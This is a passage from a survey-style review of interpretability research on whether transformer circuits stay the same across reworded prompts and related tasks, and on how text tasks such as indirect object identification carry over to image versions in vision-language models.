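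Wu and colleagues also report a case in which a borrowed circuit made the wrong verb form more likely than the correct one. They found the circuit on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. The difference was 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the borrowed one. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13. This is only one pair of prompts, and the full model's margin was small, but it shows that a circuit for "agreement" can be unsafe to use on an untested construction.

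The evidence on IOI is weaker. Wu and colleagues saw template-dependent circuits there too, but in GPT-2 small the circuits' average unfaithfulness did not fall below 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges. Low overlap between circuits is hard to interpret when they do not reproduce the model's behaviour well.

They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because a task can have an unlimited number of templates. This goes further than the results. Those templates might still use a limited number of circuits, and the 30 versions of the agreement task produced two main groups. If new templates kept falling into the existing groups, a researcher could describe the task with a few circuits, but this would be difficult if each new template needed its own circuit.

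### The same head with different inputs

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M may differ in whether a circuit found with one wording holds for another. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time, using 15 wordings and both name orders, ABBA (indirect object first) and BABA (subject first).

Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, needs no counterfactual prompt. It starts from a head that directly affects the answer and finds the position that head attends to. The vector at each position is a sum of contributions from earlier components, and the head's attention depends on those contributions only along certain directions. ACC++ ranks these directional contributions, called *signals*, and removes them in turn until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process on the heads that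 produced the removed signals, working back to the start of the model.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording. Franco and colleagues would therefore have learnt almost as much about GPT-2 small from one paraphrase in both name orders as they did from fifteen, but a single wording would have been a poor sample of the circuits in Pythia-160M.

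The split by name order in GPT-2 small fits an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues. The S-inhibition heads signal both where the repeated name first occurred and which name it was, and the position signal has the larger effect. Swapping the name order changes that position, so the standard practice of averaging ABBA and BABA prompts may combine two somewhat different computations.

Franco and colleagues then compared a representative circuit from each cluster and found many of the same signals in both. Name mover head 9 in layer 9 appears in both circuits, but the signals that direct its attention differ sharply. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to the name with that mark. In ABBA prompts the indirect object is the first item, so following that mark would pick the wrong name, and the head instead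 responds to more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and a language model also judged how well they fitted. For GPT-2 small, the descriptions of 63% of the signals fitted better than chance in a statistical test. The descriptions are therefore suggestive at best. Franco and colleagues measured the difference between the signals directly from the vectors, so it does not depend on the descriptions.

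In mGPT, a multilingual model, indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese use many of the same components. But the circuits cluster first by template structure, then by language within each cluster. The average distance between two languages' circuits also correlates with how distantly related the languages are (r = 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs.

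These results partly reconcile the findings of Nainani and colleagues with those of Wu and colleagues. A list of heads can stay the same while the information passing between them changes. A circuit therefore looks most stable when we count heads, as most descriptions of the IOI circuit do, less stable when we count edges, and least stable when we count signals. The right unit depends on the purpose. A list of heads is enough for someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing them, but predicting the answer to a new sentence also requires knowing what the heads respond to.

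### Would a sparser model use one circuit?

People can solve IOI with a single rule whatever the wording, so Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits for separate templates as a form of redundancy. A model with fewer resources might have to merge them. To test this, they used models that another team had trained to predict computer code while holding most of the weights at zero. One of these models has only 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. Earlier work had found that such models have smaller circuits for a given task, and merging across templates could have been the reason.

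The models were tested on two coding tasks. In one, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the other, it must treat "else" and "elif" differently, because a colon immediately follows only "else". The circuits compared came from different templates and used about 5.2% of the edges in each model.

| Model | Overlap across templates, quotation marks | Overlap across templates, else/elif |
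|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero parameters | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million nonzero parameters | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero parameters | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, circuits for different templates of the quotation task overlap more as the number of nonzero parameters falls, as expected if the model merges its procedures for those templates. But the overlap between circuits for *different tasks* also rises, to a comparable level. A model with fewer working parts has to use each part for more purposes, so any two of its circuits will tend to have more in common. This could explain the increase across templates even if the model still follows a separate procedure for each one.

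The comparison with the ordinary model also counts against the idea that sparsity merged the template circuits. The ordinary model in the table and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero parameters predict code about equally well, so merging should have given the sparse model the higher overlap. Its overlap is lower on quotation marks and almost identical on else/elif. Some merging may still have occurred, which Wu and colleagues say would take a closer study of the models to detect, but the overlap scores can be explained without it.

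### Parts that different tasks have in common

If crowding can raise the overlap between any two circuits, we can't conclude from shared heads alone that the model solves two tasks in the same way. This matters to researchers who hope that parts found in one narrow task will recur in others.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for that hope. It compares IOI with Colored Objects, a text task that describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. Although the tasks look different, both require the model to select one of several items mentioned earlier and repeat a word associated with it. In GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small, the two circuits share 78% of their attention heads.

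Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, question whether such overlap reflects a common algorithm. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components, where a component is an attention head or an MLP. The circuit for a task consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

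Such circuits were consistent within a task. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the circuit for an individual prompt. But they were hardly specific to the task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different method of scoring components, the gap was 5.4 points.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific to their task, since ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical prompt. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate what is distinctive about a task, while individual neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole.

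Their objection weakens Merullo and colleagues' finding less than it might seem to. Many of the components shared across tasks were MLPs, which seem to do general work that nearly every prompt requires. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the three remaining heads attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, which is not very informative about any particular task. The 78% figure counts only attention heads, so general-purpose MLPs cannot explain it. Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes the result as evidence of shared computational steps, but warns against assuming that reuse will or will not occur in another setting.

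The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects would still be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between IOI and an unrelated task in GPT-2 Medium. If IOI and addition also shared 78% of their heads, the figure for Colored Objects would be unremarkable. Studies of rewording need the same comparison. An overlap of 0.5 between two wordings is good evidence of a common circuit if unrelated tasks overlap by 0.1, but not if they overlap by 0.56, the average for the task circuits in Li and Subramani's study.

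### What a low overlap can mean

Low overlap needs a comparison too. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit of 10 edges for each of two wordings, and 4 of the edges are the same. The overlap, or Jaccard index, is

4 / (10 + 10 − 4) = 4/16 = 0.25

The circuits found with the two wordings have an overlap of only 0.25, but some of that difference may come from the search rather than the wording. Suppose the researcher draws new prompts in the original wording, repeats the search, and finds another 10-edge circuit that shares 6 edges with the first. The overlap is 6 / (10 + 10 − 6) = 6/14, or about 0.43. Most of the drop from a perfect score of 1 then comes from repeating the search, and only the further drop from 0.43 to 0.25 suggests that the wording matters.

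Circuit size also affects the score. If the second wording had produced a circuit of 40 edges that included all 10 original ones, the overlap would again have been 10/40, or 0.25, even though the whole original circuit would have carried over. The same effect is smaller in Nainani and colleagues' circuits, where the edge overlap between IOI and DoubleIO is 110/120, or 0.92.

**Resampling.** The second search in the example measures *resampling variance*, or how much a circuit changes when a researcher draws new prompts from the same source. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied it for EAP-IG, a widely used form of attribution patching that scores edges. According to Wu and colleagues, they found that EAP-IG gave significantly different circuits for new samples of the same data, and that paraphrasing could change the circuits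 greatly.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG combines the steps between the counterfactual prompt and the clean one. It gives the gradient at every step the same weight, whereas their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step:

EAP-IG = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP = sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change during the step)

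An activation might change by 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 0, and not change in the second, when the gradient is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, giving a score of 1 × 1 = 1. CEAP multiplies the gradient by the change within each step, giving 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0. CEAP's score is the sensible one, because the activation changed only while the output was insensitive to it. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's did, and often better. The circuits still differed between templates when they used CEAP, so a noisy scoring method does not explain those differences.

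Two reasonable methods can find different circuits on the same data. Li and Subramani scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Comparing a circuit from one paper with a circuit for a reworded version of the task from another therefore reveals little about the effect of wording if the papers used different methods.

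Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are also highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in how a researcher ablates, or removes, the rest of the model. They argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. In the DoubleIO results, for example, the path from Mary's repetition is fixed at its average, so the circuit no longer has to choose between two repeated names, which is the hard part of the task.

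A weak response from the full model can also distort a single prompt's score. Wu and colleagues found an agreement prompt on which a circuit's unfaithfulness reached 20, while most prompts from the same template had low scores. Such extreme scores usually occurred when the full model hardly responded to the change in the noun's number. Rewording often makes a model less confident, so a study of rewording should report the absolute gap between the circuit and the model as well as the ratio.

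**Several circuits for one task.** The most awkward possibility is that no unique circuit exists even for one set of prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform IOI with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, of which 96 were the same:

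96 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 96) = 96/2,351 = 0.041

Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, and the circuits shared only about twice that many. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. When the searches left out the penalty and differed only in their random starting point, 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

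Given these results, low overlap between circuits does not establish that rewording has changed the model's mechanism, because overlap can be just as low when neither the wording nor the model changes. Chen and colleagues also found that EAP, the simpler method on which EAP-IG builds, returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

It is less clear what the alternative circuits show about the full model. Chen and colleagues think the model normally contains many active mechanisms for the same task. They point out that removing either circuit reduces the model's performance to about chance. But removing more than a thousand edges might damage the model whatever those edges do. Li and Subramani control for this by also removing a random set of the same size, and a similar control would be useful here.

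The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues report is a reason for caution. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 of layer 10, then to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the inputs that normally direct the head's attention are zero, so it probably attends to all positions about equally. Because the repeated name appears twice and the other name once, the head would lower the repeated name's logit more. This would solve most IOI prompts, but in the full model the same head attends to the right answer and makes it less likely. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets its answers by using the head in a way the full model does not.

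Stricter criteria seem to reduce the number of circuits that qualify. Using a method called edge pruning, Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits with an overlap as low as 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the answer right, but no lower than 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Fewer sets of edges can reproduce all of the model's predictions than can choose between two names. A task with two possible answers may therefore make a circuit look less unique than a stricter test would.

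Name order matters here too. When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they prohibited the edges from the start, their search found sparse circuits that performed well for ABBA prompts alone and for BABA prompts alone, but no circuit for IOI as a whole with more than 80% accuracy. The three edges looked essential to the task because one circuit was required to handle both name orders.

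### Telling a different mechanism from different parts

A low overlap could mean that the model solves the reworded task by a different procedure, or that it follows the same procedure with different heads. To distinguish these, a researcher has to specify an intermediate quantity that the procedure computes and then intervene on it. In IOI, this could be the position where the repeated name first occurred.

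The researcher would find the heads that carry this information in each wording separately. They would then take the output of these heads on a prompt in one wording, where the repeated name came second, and insert it into a prompt in the other wording, where the repeated name came first. This is possible even if the heads differ, because they all write vectors of the same length to the residual stream. If the model treats the wrong name as the repeated one and reverses its answer, it uses the same intermediate quantity in the same form for both wordings. Wang and colleagues obtained such a reversal within their original templates. A reversal between wordings whose circuits share few heads would be strong evidence that mostly different heads implement the same mechanism.

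However, the inserted output must not already contain the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selected one set of heads on symbolic prompts and another on natural-language prompts, then tested equally large sets on the same natural-language prompts. The heads from the symbolic prompts had some of the intended effect, which suggests partial reuse. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so those heads might help combine the evidence or only help produce the answer. IOI allows a cleaner test if the two prompts use different names, because a signal about position can then reverse the answer without containing either of the names the model must choose between.

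If the answer does not change, the model might still use the same quantity for both wordings but encode it differently. A researcher could fit a simple translation from one encoding to the other on some prompts and test it on new ones. The translation has to be simple, because a flexible enough one could learn to produce the right answer by itself.

Showing that a model uses two different mechanisms would require a pair of interventions with opposite results. Franco and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small suggests such a pair. Removing the signal that marks a name as the second item in a pair should make the model fail on BABA prompts and leave ABBA prompts largely unaffected. Removing the more general signals about repeated structure should do the reverse. If both predictions held, the model would have two mechanisms for IOI, even though the same name mover head produces the answer in each.

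## Turning a text template into an image task: what is kept and what is lost

The reworded prompts in these studies were all text. An image version replaces part of the prompt with a picture, so researchers have to meet each requirement of circuit analysis in a new way.

One example is the question "What colour is the object left of the cube?", where "left of" means the nearest neighbour on that side. The text prompt first lists the objects: "From left to right, there is a red sphere, a blue cube and a green cylinder." In the image version, a program draws the same three objects in a row on a plain background. The answer to both is "red".

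### Slots and patches

In the text version, the first colour word can be at the same token position in every prompt if all the words that can fill a given slot have the same number of tokens. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged text, limits patching to damage that leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

Nikankin and colleagues ran into this problem with a similar task about four objects in a row. Shape names differ in how many tokens they have, so the text prompts describe the objects only by colour ("a green object, a yellow object") and could not include a question about a cube, although the pictures also show the shapes.

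Pictures of a fixed size avoid this problem, because the model always divides them into the same number of patches. But a visual token corresponds to a place in the picture, and that place may have a different role from one picture to the next. The same token might cover part of the red sphere in one scene and bare ground in another, and an average over both would be hard to interpret.

Objects also rarely fit the patches. If patches are 14 pixels square, a 60-by-60-pixel object touches 25 to 36 of them, and some of these also contain background. A 14-by-14-pixel object can fit in one patch, but moving it 7 pixels down and 7 to the right spreads it over four. Two small objects can also share a patch, so neither has a visual token to itself.

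In a drawn scene, researchers can avoid this by aligning the objects to the patch grid. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, drew Go boards with stones of 14 by 14 pixels, the size of one patch in their model. For Qwen3-VL, which merges each two-by-two block of 16-pixel patches into one token, they enlarged the stones to 32 by 32 pixels. The sphere, cube and cylinder could likewise each fill one cell of an invisible grid. If the scenes always used the same three cells, each object's position would be as fixed as a slot in a sentence. However, shapes this small might be hard for the model to tell apart.

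Even then, information about an object may not stay in its own token, because the image encoder mixes information between patches. Pang and colleagues checked this in a small model they had trained. They masked one to five tokens that stood for black stones, and the model's count fell by exactly the number masked. This is good evidence that each token in that model held the information about its own stone. However, the encoder had only two layers, and a deeper one has more opportunities to mix information between patches.

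The question's words are the same whatever the picture shows, so Nikankin and colleagues could match the query and generation positions of their text and image versions. But no single word in a list corresponds to a single image patch, so for the data positions they compared components regardless of position.

### Noise or a matched image

Matched counterfactuals are now standard for text. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt. In the example, replacing "red" with "yellow" changes the answer to "yellow", while every other token keeps the same input embedding.

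Early work on VLMs used noise instead. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, a VLM that keeps the image outside the sequence of words. Its question encoder uses *cross-attention*, in which attention heads at the words attend to image patches, and a separate decoder produces the answer. They multiplied the vectors of all 577 patches by noise drawn once per image, then restored the clean activation at one layer and one word at a time.

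On average across 200 questions about colour, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had a large effect. To explain this, Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the words and image separately until the end, or that its last layers might override what earlier layers contribute.

The later paper *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) raised a third possibility, that the result came from the noise. The study used pairs of images that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. It patched activations at the words of a question that offers both answers, so it did not need to align the image patches. The middle MLP layers of BLIP had large effects with these pairs, whereas only the last MLP layer stood out with noise. The study found a similar contrast in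 LLaVA, which, unlike BLIP, puts visual tokens into the same sequence as the words.

Noise can mislead partly because it removes too much. Recolouring the sphere changes only its colour, but strong noise on every patch also hides the shapes, their order and whether there are any objects. A component that only detects the presence of objects could then look important for the question about colour.

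In the IOI circuit, Zhang and Nanda found that noise disrupts the name movers as well as the duplicate token head mentioned earlier. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the indirect object. Swapping one name for the other preserved this pattern but exchanged the names' roles, while adding noise split the attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. These heads looked about half as important under noise because it had also disrupted the name movers' inputs.

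The logit difference compares the correct answer with a wrong one. If the image is changed to show a yellow sphere, "yellow" is the obvious choice for the wrong answer. There is no such choice with a noisy image, because it has no correct answer of its own. When Zhang and Nanda tested noise, they had to take the wrong answer from the swapped prompt.

But the case against noise is weaker than Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest. They cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise can produce "illusory" results, but Zhang and Nanda only raised that possibility. They explicitly did not claim that their own noise results were illusory, and they accept noise as a fallback when no suitable swap exists. Golovanevsky and colleagues also favour matched images partly because the results resemble earlier findings in text models, but a VLM need not work the same way.

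The two methods may measure different things. Adding noise locates components that carry any visual information the answer depends on, while using a matched image locates those that distinguish a puppy from a goat. Researchers still use noise for the broader purpose. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of why VLMs name objects that are not in the picture, adds enough noise to every visual token to reduce accuracy to chance. A matched image is better for the question about the cube because the aim is to separate the steps that lead to "red".

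### Changing one thing in a picture

Golovanevsky and colleagues use two different photographs for most of their pairs, so the grass, light and camera angle differ as well as the animal. They argue that this does little harm because image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, give a reason to doubt this. They replaced objects in photographs with silhouettes and asked InstructBLIP, another VLM, to name them. It was right 41.7% of the time with the original background, but only 19.4% with a white one. The background can evidently help identify the object. If goats appear on hillsides more often than puppies do, patching may restore information about the hillside as well as the goat.

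Editing a single photograph gives more control. Golovanevsky and colleagues tried this with an image generator, for example changing a man sitting on sand to a man sitting on a chair. The patching results resembled those from their pairs of photographs, but some edited images strayed from the original or had defects such as extra fingers. *V-SEAM* (2025) uses a similar tool to change one attribute, object or relation. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a VLM selects a small object, an image editor removes or recolours it, and a filter rejects pairs in which too many pixels changed.

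These edits are still less exact than replacing a word. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which studies how VLMs judge whether an image and a request are safe together, reports that 46 of its 60 edited pairs had pixel differences outside the intended region. Even a perfect edit could change visual tokens elsewhere, because the encoder mixes information across the image. Patching the tokens in the edited region therefore tests the information in those tokens, which may differ from what the pixels in that region show.

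When the two answers are "left" and "right", there is a simpler method than repainting. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips photographs horizontally, which swaps the answers. A flip would also work for the example scene, where it would put the green cylinder to the left of the cube. But a flip moves almost everything in a photograph, so it cannot isolate the position of one object.

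Drawn scenes offer the most control, because the program can redraw the scene with any single fact altered. Each change traces a different part of the computation:

| Change to the example | New answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour the sphere yellow | Yellow | The colour of the chosen object |
| Exchange the sphere and the cylinder | Green | Which object is on the left |
| Exchange the cube and the cylinder | Green | Where the cube is |
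| Ask about "right of the cube" | Green | How the question directs the choice |

The last change does not alter the picture, so it works equally well in the text and image versions. But it cannot reveal much about perception, because the model receives the same visual information both times.

Nikankin and colleagues used a less specific counterfactual, pairing each prompt with a random one from the same task that had a different answer. In the example, the second scene could differ from the first in the colours, the order and the position of the cube. Random pairs are easy to make in both versions and help find everything the model uses for the task, but they cannot separate finding the cube from naming a colour.

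### One-word answers

Digits, colour words, and "left" and "right" are usually single tokens, so researchers can still compute a logit difference, but they have to check how the model writes its answers. When Palit and colleagues tested BLIP, it scored 80.23% on colour questions, 26.30% on location and 3.27% on counting. The counting score was so low largely because BLIP tends to answer with digits, while the dataset's answers are words, so "2" did not match "two". BLIP also phrased locations differently from the dataset. Palit and colleagues continued with only the colour questions.

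Many prompts now specify the answer format. For example, Nikankin and colleagues end their counting questions with "Answer in a single number". Tokenisation still rules out some prompts. Their task about coloured objects in a row requires each colour to be a single token, and they could use only 472 text prompts for Pixtral-12B, compared with 1,865 for each of the other two models.

Answers that take several tokens, as in arithmetic, are also awkward. Nikankin and colleagues scored only the first token and made sure that the counterfactual answer began with a different one. For a model that splits numbers into digits, 12 and 17 would be an unusable pair because both begin with 1.

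A strict format can also keep a model from performing its best, so Pang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL to reason in writing before giving a count.

Offering two options in the question keeps the answer short but makes guessing easier. Golovanevsky and colleagues offered two options, and BLIP still gave exactly the right wording for only 16.1% of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects. They analysed only the questions BLIP answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

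### Steps and perception

The usual tasks differ in how fully a researcher can write down an algorithm for them. Counting has a clear algorithm, which is to pick out each object and add one to the total. Pang and colleagues divide counting into separating the objects, representing how many there are, and producing the number as a word. A transformer doesn't have to add the objects one at a time, but researchers can at least test for these stages.

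A spatial relation takes fewer steps. The model could find the cube, compare the other objects' horizontal positions with the cube's, and choose the nearest one on the left. Naming a colour takes almost no steps beyond matching a region's appearance to a word. Researchers can still find components that matter for colour, but they have few intermediate steps to match them with.

The example combines all of this except counting. In the picture, the model has to find the cube, find its neighbour and name the neighbour's colour. In the text, "left of" has become "earlier in the list", so the model can find the word "cube", go back one item and copy the colour word. A head could copy "red" from the prompt much as the name movers copy "Mary", whereas the picture contains no word to copy.

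The two versions share a question and an answer, but the text version also removes most of the work of perception. Its objects are already separate, each with a name and a colour, and they are listed in the right order with nothing else around them. To get the same information from the picture, the model has to work out which patches belong to one object, recognise a cube and judge its position relative to the others.

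This limits what comparing the text and image versions can establish. A model that does worse on the picture may process "left of" correctly but fail to recognise the cube. Similarly, if the circuits differ at the data positions, the model might still select between the objects in the same way once it has identified them.

Researchers could narrow the gap by making the text less helpful. In Pang and colleagues' text version of counting, the model has to find the target characters in a string of 361, matching the number of visual tokens for the board. For the example, a prompt could scatter letters over a grid of mostly empty cells, so that the model has to compare columns to find what is to the left of the cube. But a letter would still start with the same vector every time, whereas a sphere can look different depending on its size and the light.

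### Answers the model could guess

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Chandhok and colleagues give the example of a man and a chair, where the man is probably on the chair. To reduce such guessing, they took their spatial questions from PaintSkills, a set of generated scenes in which all arrangements of objects are equally likely.

They also ran a *blind baseline*, which gives the questions to a language model that receives no image. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the kind of language model on which it is built:

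| Task | LLaVA-1.5, with image | Vicuna, blind | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations in generated scenes | 63.0% | 25.6% | 25.0% |
| Common objects in photographs | 90.2% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Bird species | 34.6% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 19.9% | 11.6% | 6.6% |

Without any image, Vicuna did barely better than chance on spatial relations, so guessing from the wording cannot explain much of LLaVA's score. Guessing could explain more of the score on dog breeds, where Vicuna scored 5.0 points above chance and LLaVA scored 13.3 points above. Chandhok and colleagues report no image-free baseline for counting or colour, although a model could easily guess that a banana is yellow.

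Vicuna also lacks LLaVA's training on images, so testing it cannot reveal guesses that LLaVA learned from questions about pictures. Giving LLaVA itself a blank image would be a more direct test.

Some shortcuts use only part of the picture. If the cube is always in the middle of three objects, the answer is the colour of the leftmost object, or the first colour word in the text. The model could then answer without using the cube, just as it could repeat the first name if IOI used only ABBA prompts. Putting the cube at the right-hand end in some scenes removes this shortcut.

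A model could also pick any colour it sees. With eight possible colours, blind guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, but choosing at random among three differently coloured objects would be right 33% of the time. Ruling out the cube's own colour would raise this to 50%. An accuracy of 45% would therefore be well above blind guessing, but it would not show that the model understands "left of".

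Matched images help identify guesses made without using the picture, because the question stays the same while the correct answer changes. A model that ignored the picture would give the same answer for both images and get at least one wrong. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* excludes such cases by keeping only pairs of original and flipped photographs where the model answers correctly for both.

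### Kept, weakened and lost

| What the text task provides | In the image version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A one-token answer | Kept | Digits, colour words and left/right still work if the model follows the format |
| Fixed positions for the question and answer | Kept | The wording does not depend on the picture |
| A definite wrong answer to compare | Kept with matched images, lost with noise | Only a matched image has a correct answer of its own |
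| A fixed position for each object | Weakened in drawn scenes, lost in most photographs | A program can align objects to patches, but the encoder may still spread information |
| A change in one respect only | Weakened | Drawn scenes allow exact changes to the pixels, but other visual tokens may change too |
| An algorithm to test | Kept for counting, weakened for spatial relations, mostly lost for colour | Naming a colour has few steps that a researcher can write down |
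| Objects already separated and named | Lost | The model has to do the perceptual work itself |

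## Do the text and image versions of a task use the same mechanism?

Two studies found little overlap between the components that VLMs use for the text and image versions of a task, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether one set of components could replace the other, and found that many of them do the same job. Pang and colleagues, who studied only counting and did not run this test, concluded that VLMs have no common representation of number for text and images.

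### Five tasks in two versions

Nikankin and colleagues made text and image versions of five tasks:

- **Counting.** The model gets a list of seven objects ("book tree book cup cup ball tree") or a generated picture of objects, and counts those of one kind. The researchers checked the number of objects in each picture by hand.
- **Arithmetic.** A calculation such as "56 + 14" appears as text or as large black print in a white image.
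- **Spatial ordering.** The model names the colour of, say, the third of four objects from the left. The pictures come from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes.
- **Factual recall.** The prompt names or shows a person or landmark and asks for the person's sport or instrument, or the landmark's country. The researchers removed photographs that gave away the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball.
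- **Sentiment.** The model decides whether a scene, given as a caption or a generated picture, is happy, sad or neutral.

The models were usually more accurate on text than on images. The table shows text accuracy minus image accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means the model did better on images.

| Task | Qwen2-7B-VL | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
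| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Spatial ordering | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

Pixtral got only about a quarter of the arithmetic right in either version, so its arithmetic circuits deserve less weight than the others.

The researchers used templated prompts with one-word answers. They scored components by attribution patching on three-quarters of the prompts and measured faithfulness on the rest. For each model, task and version, they took the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. They report that these circuits contain on average 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, although the sizes they list for individual circuits average about 5% and 13%. A picture takes up more tokens than a short text, and the same head counts as a separate component at each token, so the difference does not mean that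 the image versions need a more complicated procedure.

### Normalised overlap

Two large circuits will share some components by chance. If one random set contains 7% of a model's components and another contains 15%, about 1% of the components will be in both sets and about 21% in at least one, which gives an overlap of 0.05. Nikankin and colleagues correct for this with a *normalised overlap*:

normalised overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

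A normalised overlap of 0 means that the text and image circuits overlap as much as random circuits of the same sizes would, and 1 means that they are identical. For example, if the two circuits overlapped by 0.20 and random circuits by 0.05, the score would be (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.158. The researchers scored heads and neurons separately, because neurons are far more numerous, and averaged the two scores.

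The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, which hold the picture or the text that replaces it. It averaged 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position, where the model produces its answer.

These percentages understate how much the circuits share. If two circuits are the same size and chance overlap is negligible, an overlap of 12% means each shares about 21% of its components with the other, and an overlap of 38% means about 55%. So the circuits are mostly separate while the model processes the question, but they may share about half their components at the last position. The low overlap for the question is more surprising, because its wording is almost the same in both versions.

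As the studies of rewording showed, low overlap alone does not establish that the mechanisms differ.

### The swap test

To find out whether different components do the same job, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged parts of the circuits. For the question part of the counting task, the test works as follows:

1. Divide the text circuit and the image circuit into their data, query and generation parts.
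2. Replace the query part of the text circuit with the query part of the image circuit, matching each word of the question to its counterpart.
3. Run the model on text prompts with only this mixed circuit intact. Every component outside it takes its value from a counterfactual prompt.
4. Measure the faithfulness of the mixed circuit.
5. Do the same in the other direction, putting the text circuit's query part into the image circuit and running it on pictures, and average the two results.

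They then rescaled the result so that 0 is the score with a random query part of the same size and 1 is the score of the original circuit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original circuit has a faithfulness of 0.82, a random query part reduces it to 0.30, and the borrowed part gives 0.77. The rescaled score is (0.77 − 0.30) / (0.82 − 0.30), or about 0.90.

Exchanging the query or generation parts of the text and image circuits had little effect on faithfulness in any task, but exchanging the data parts reduced it to the level of random components. The researchers concluded that the two circuits process the question and produce the answer in functionally equivalent ways, and differ mainly in how they process the data.

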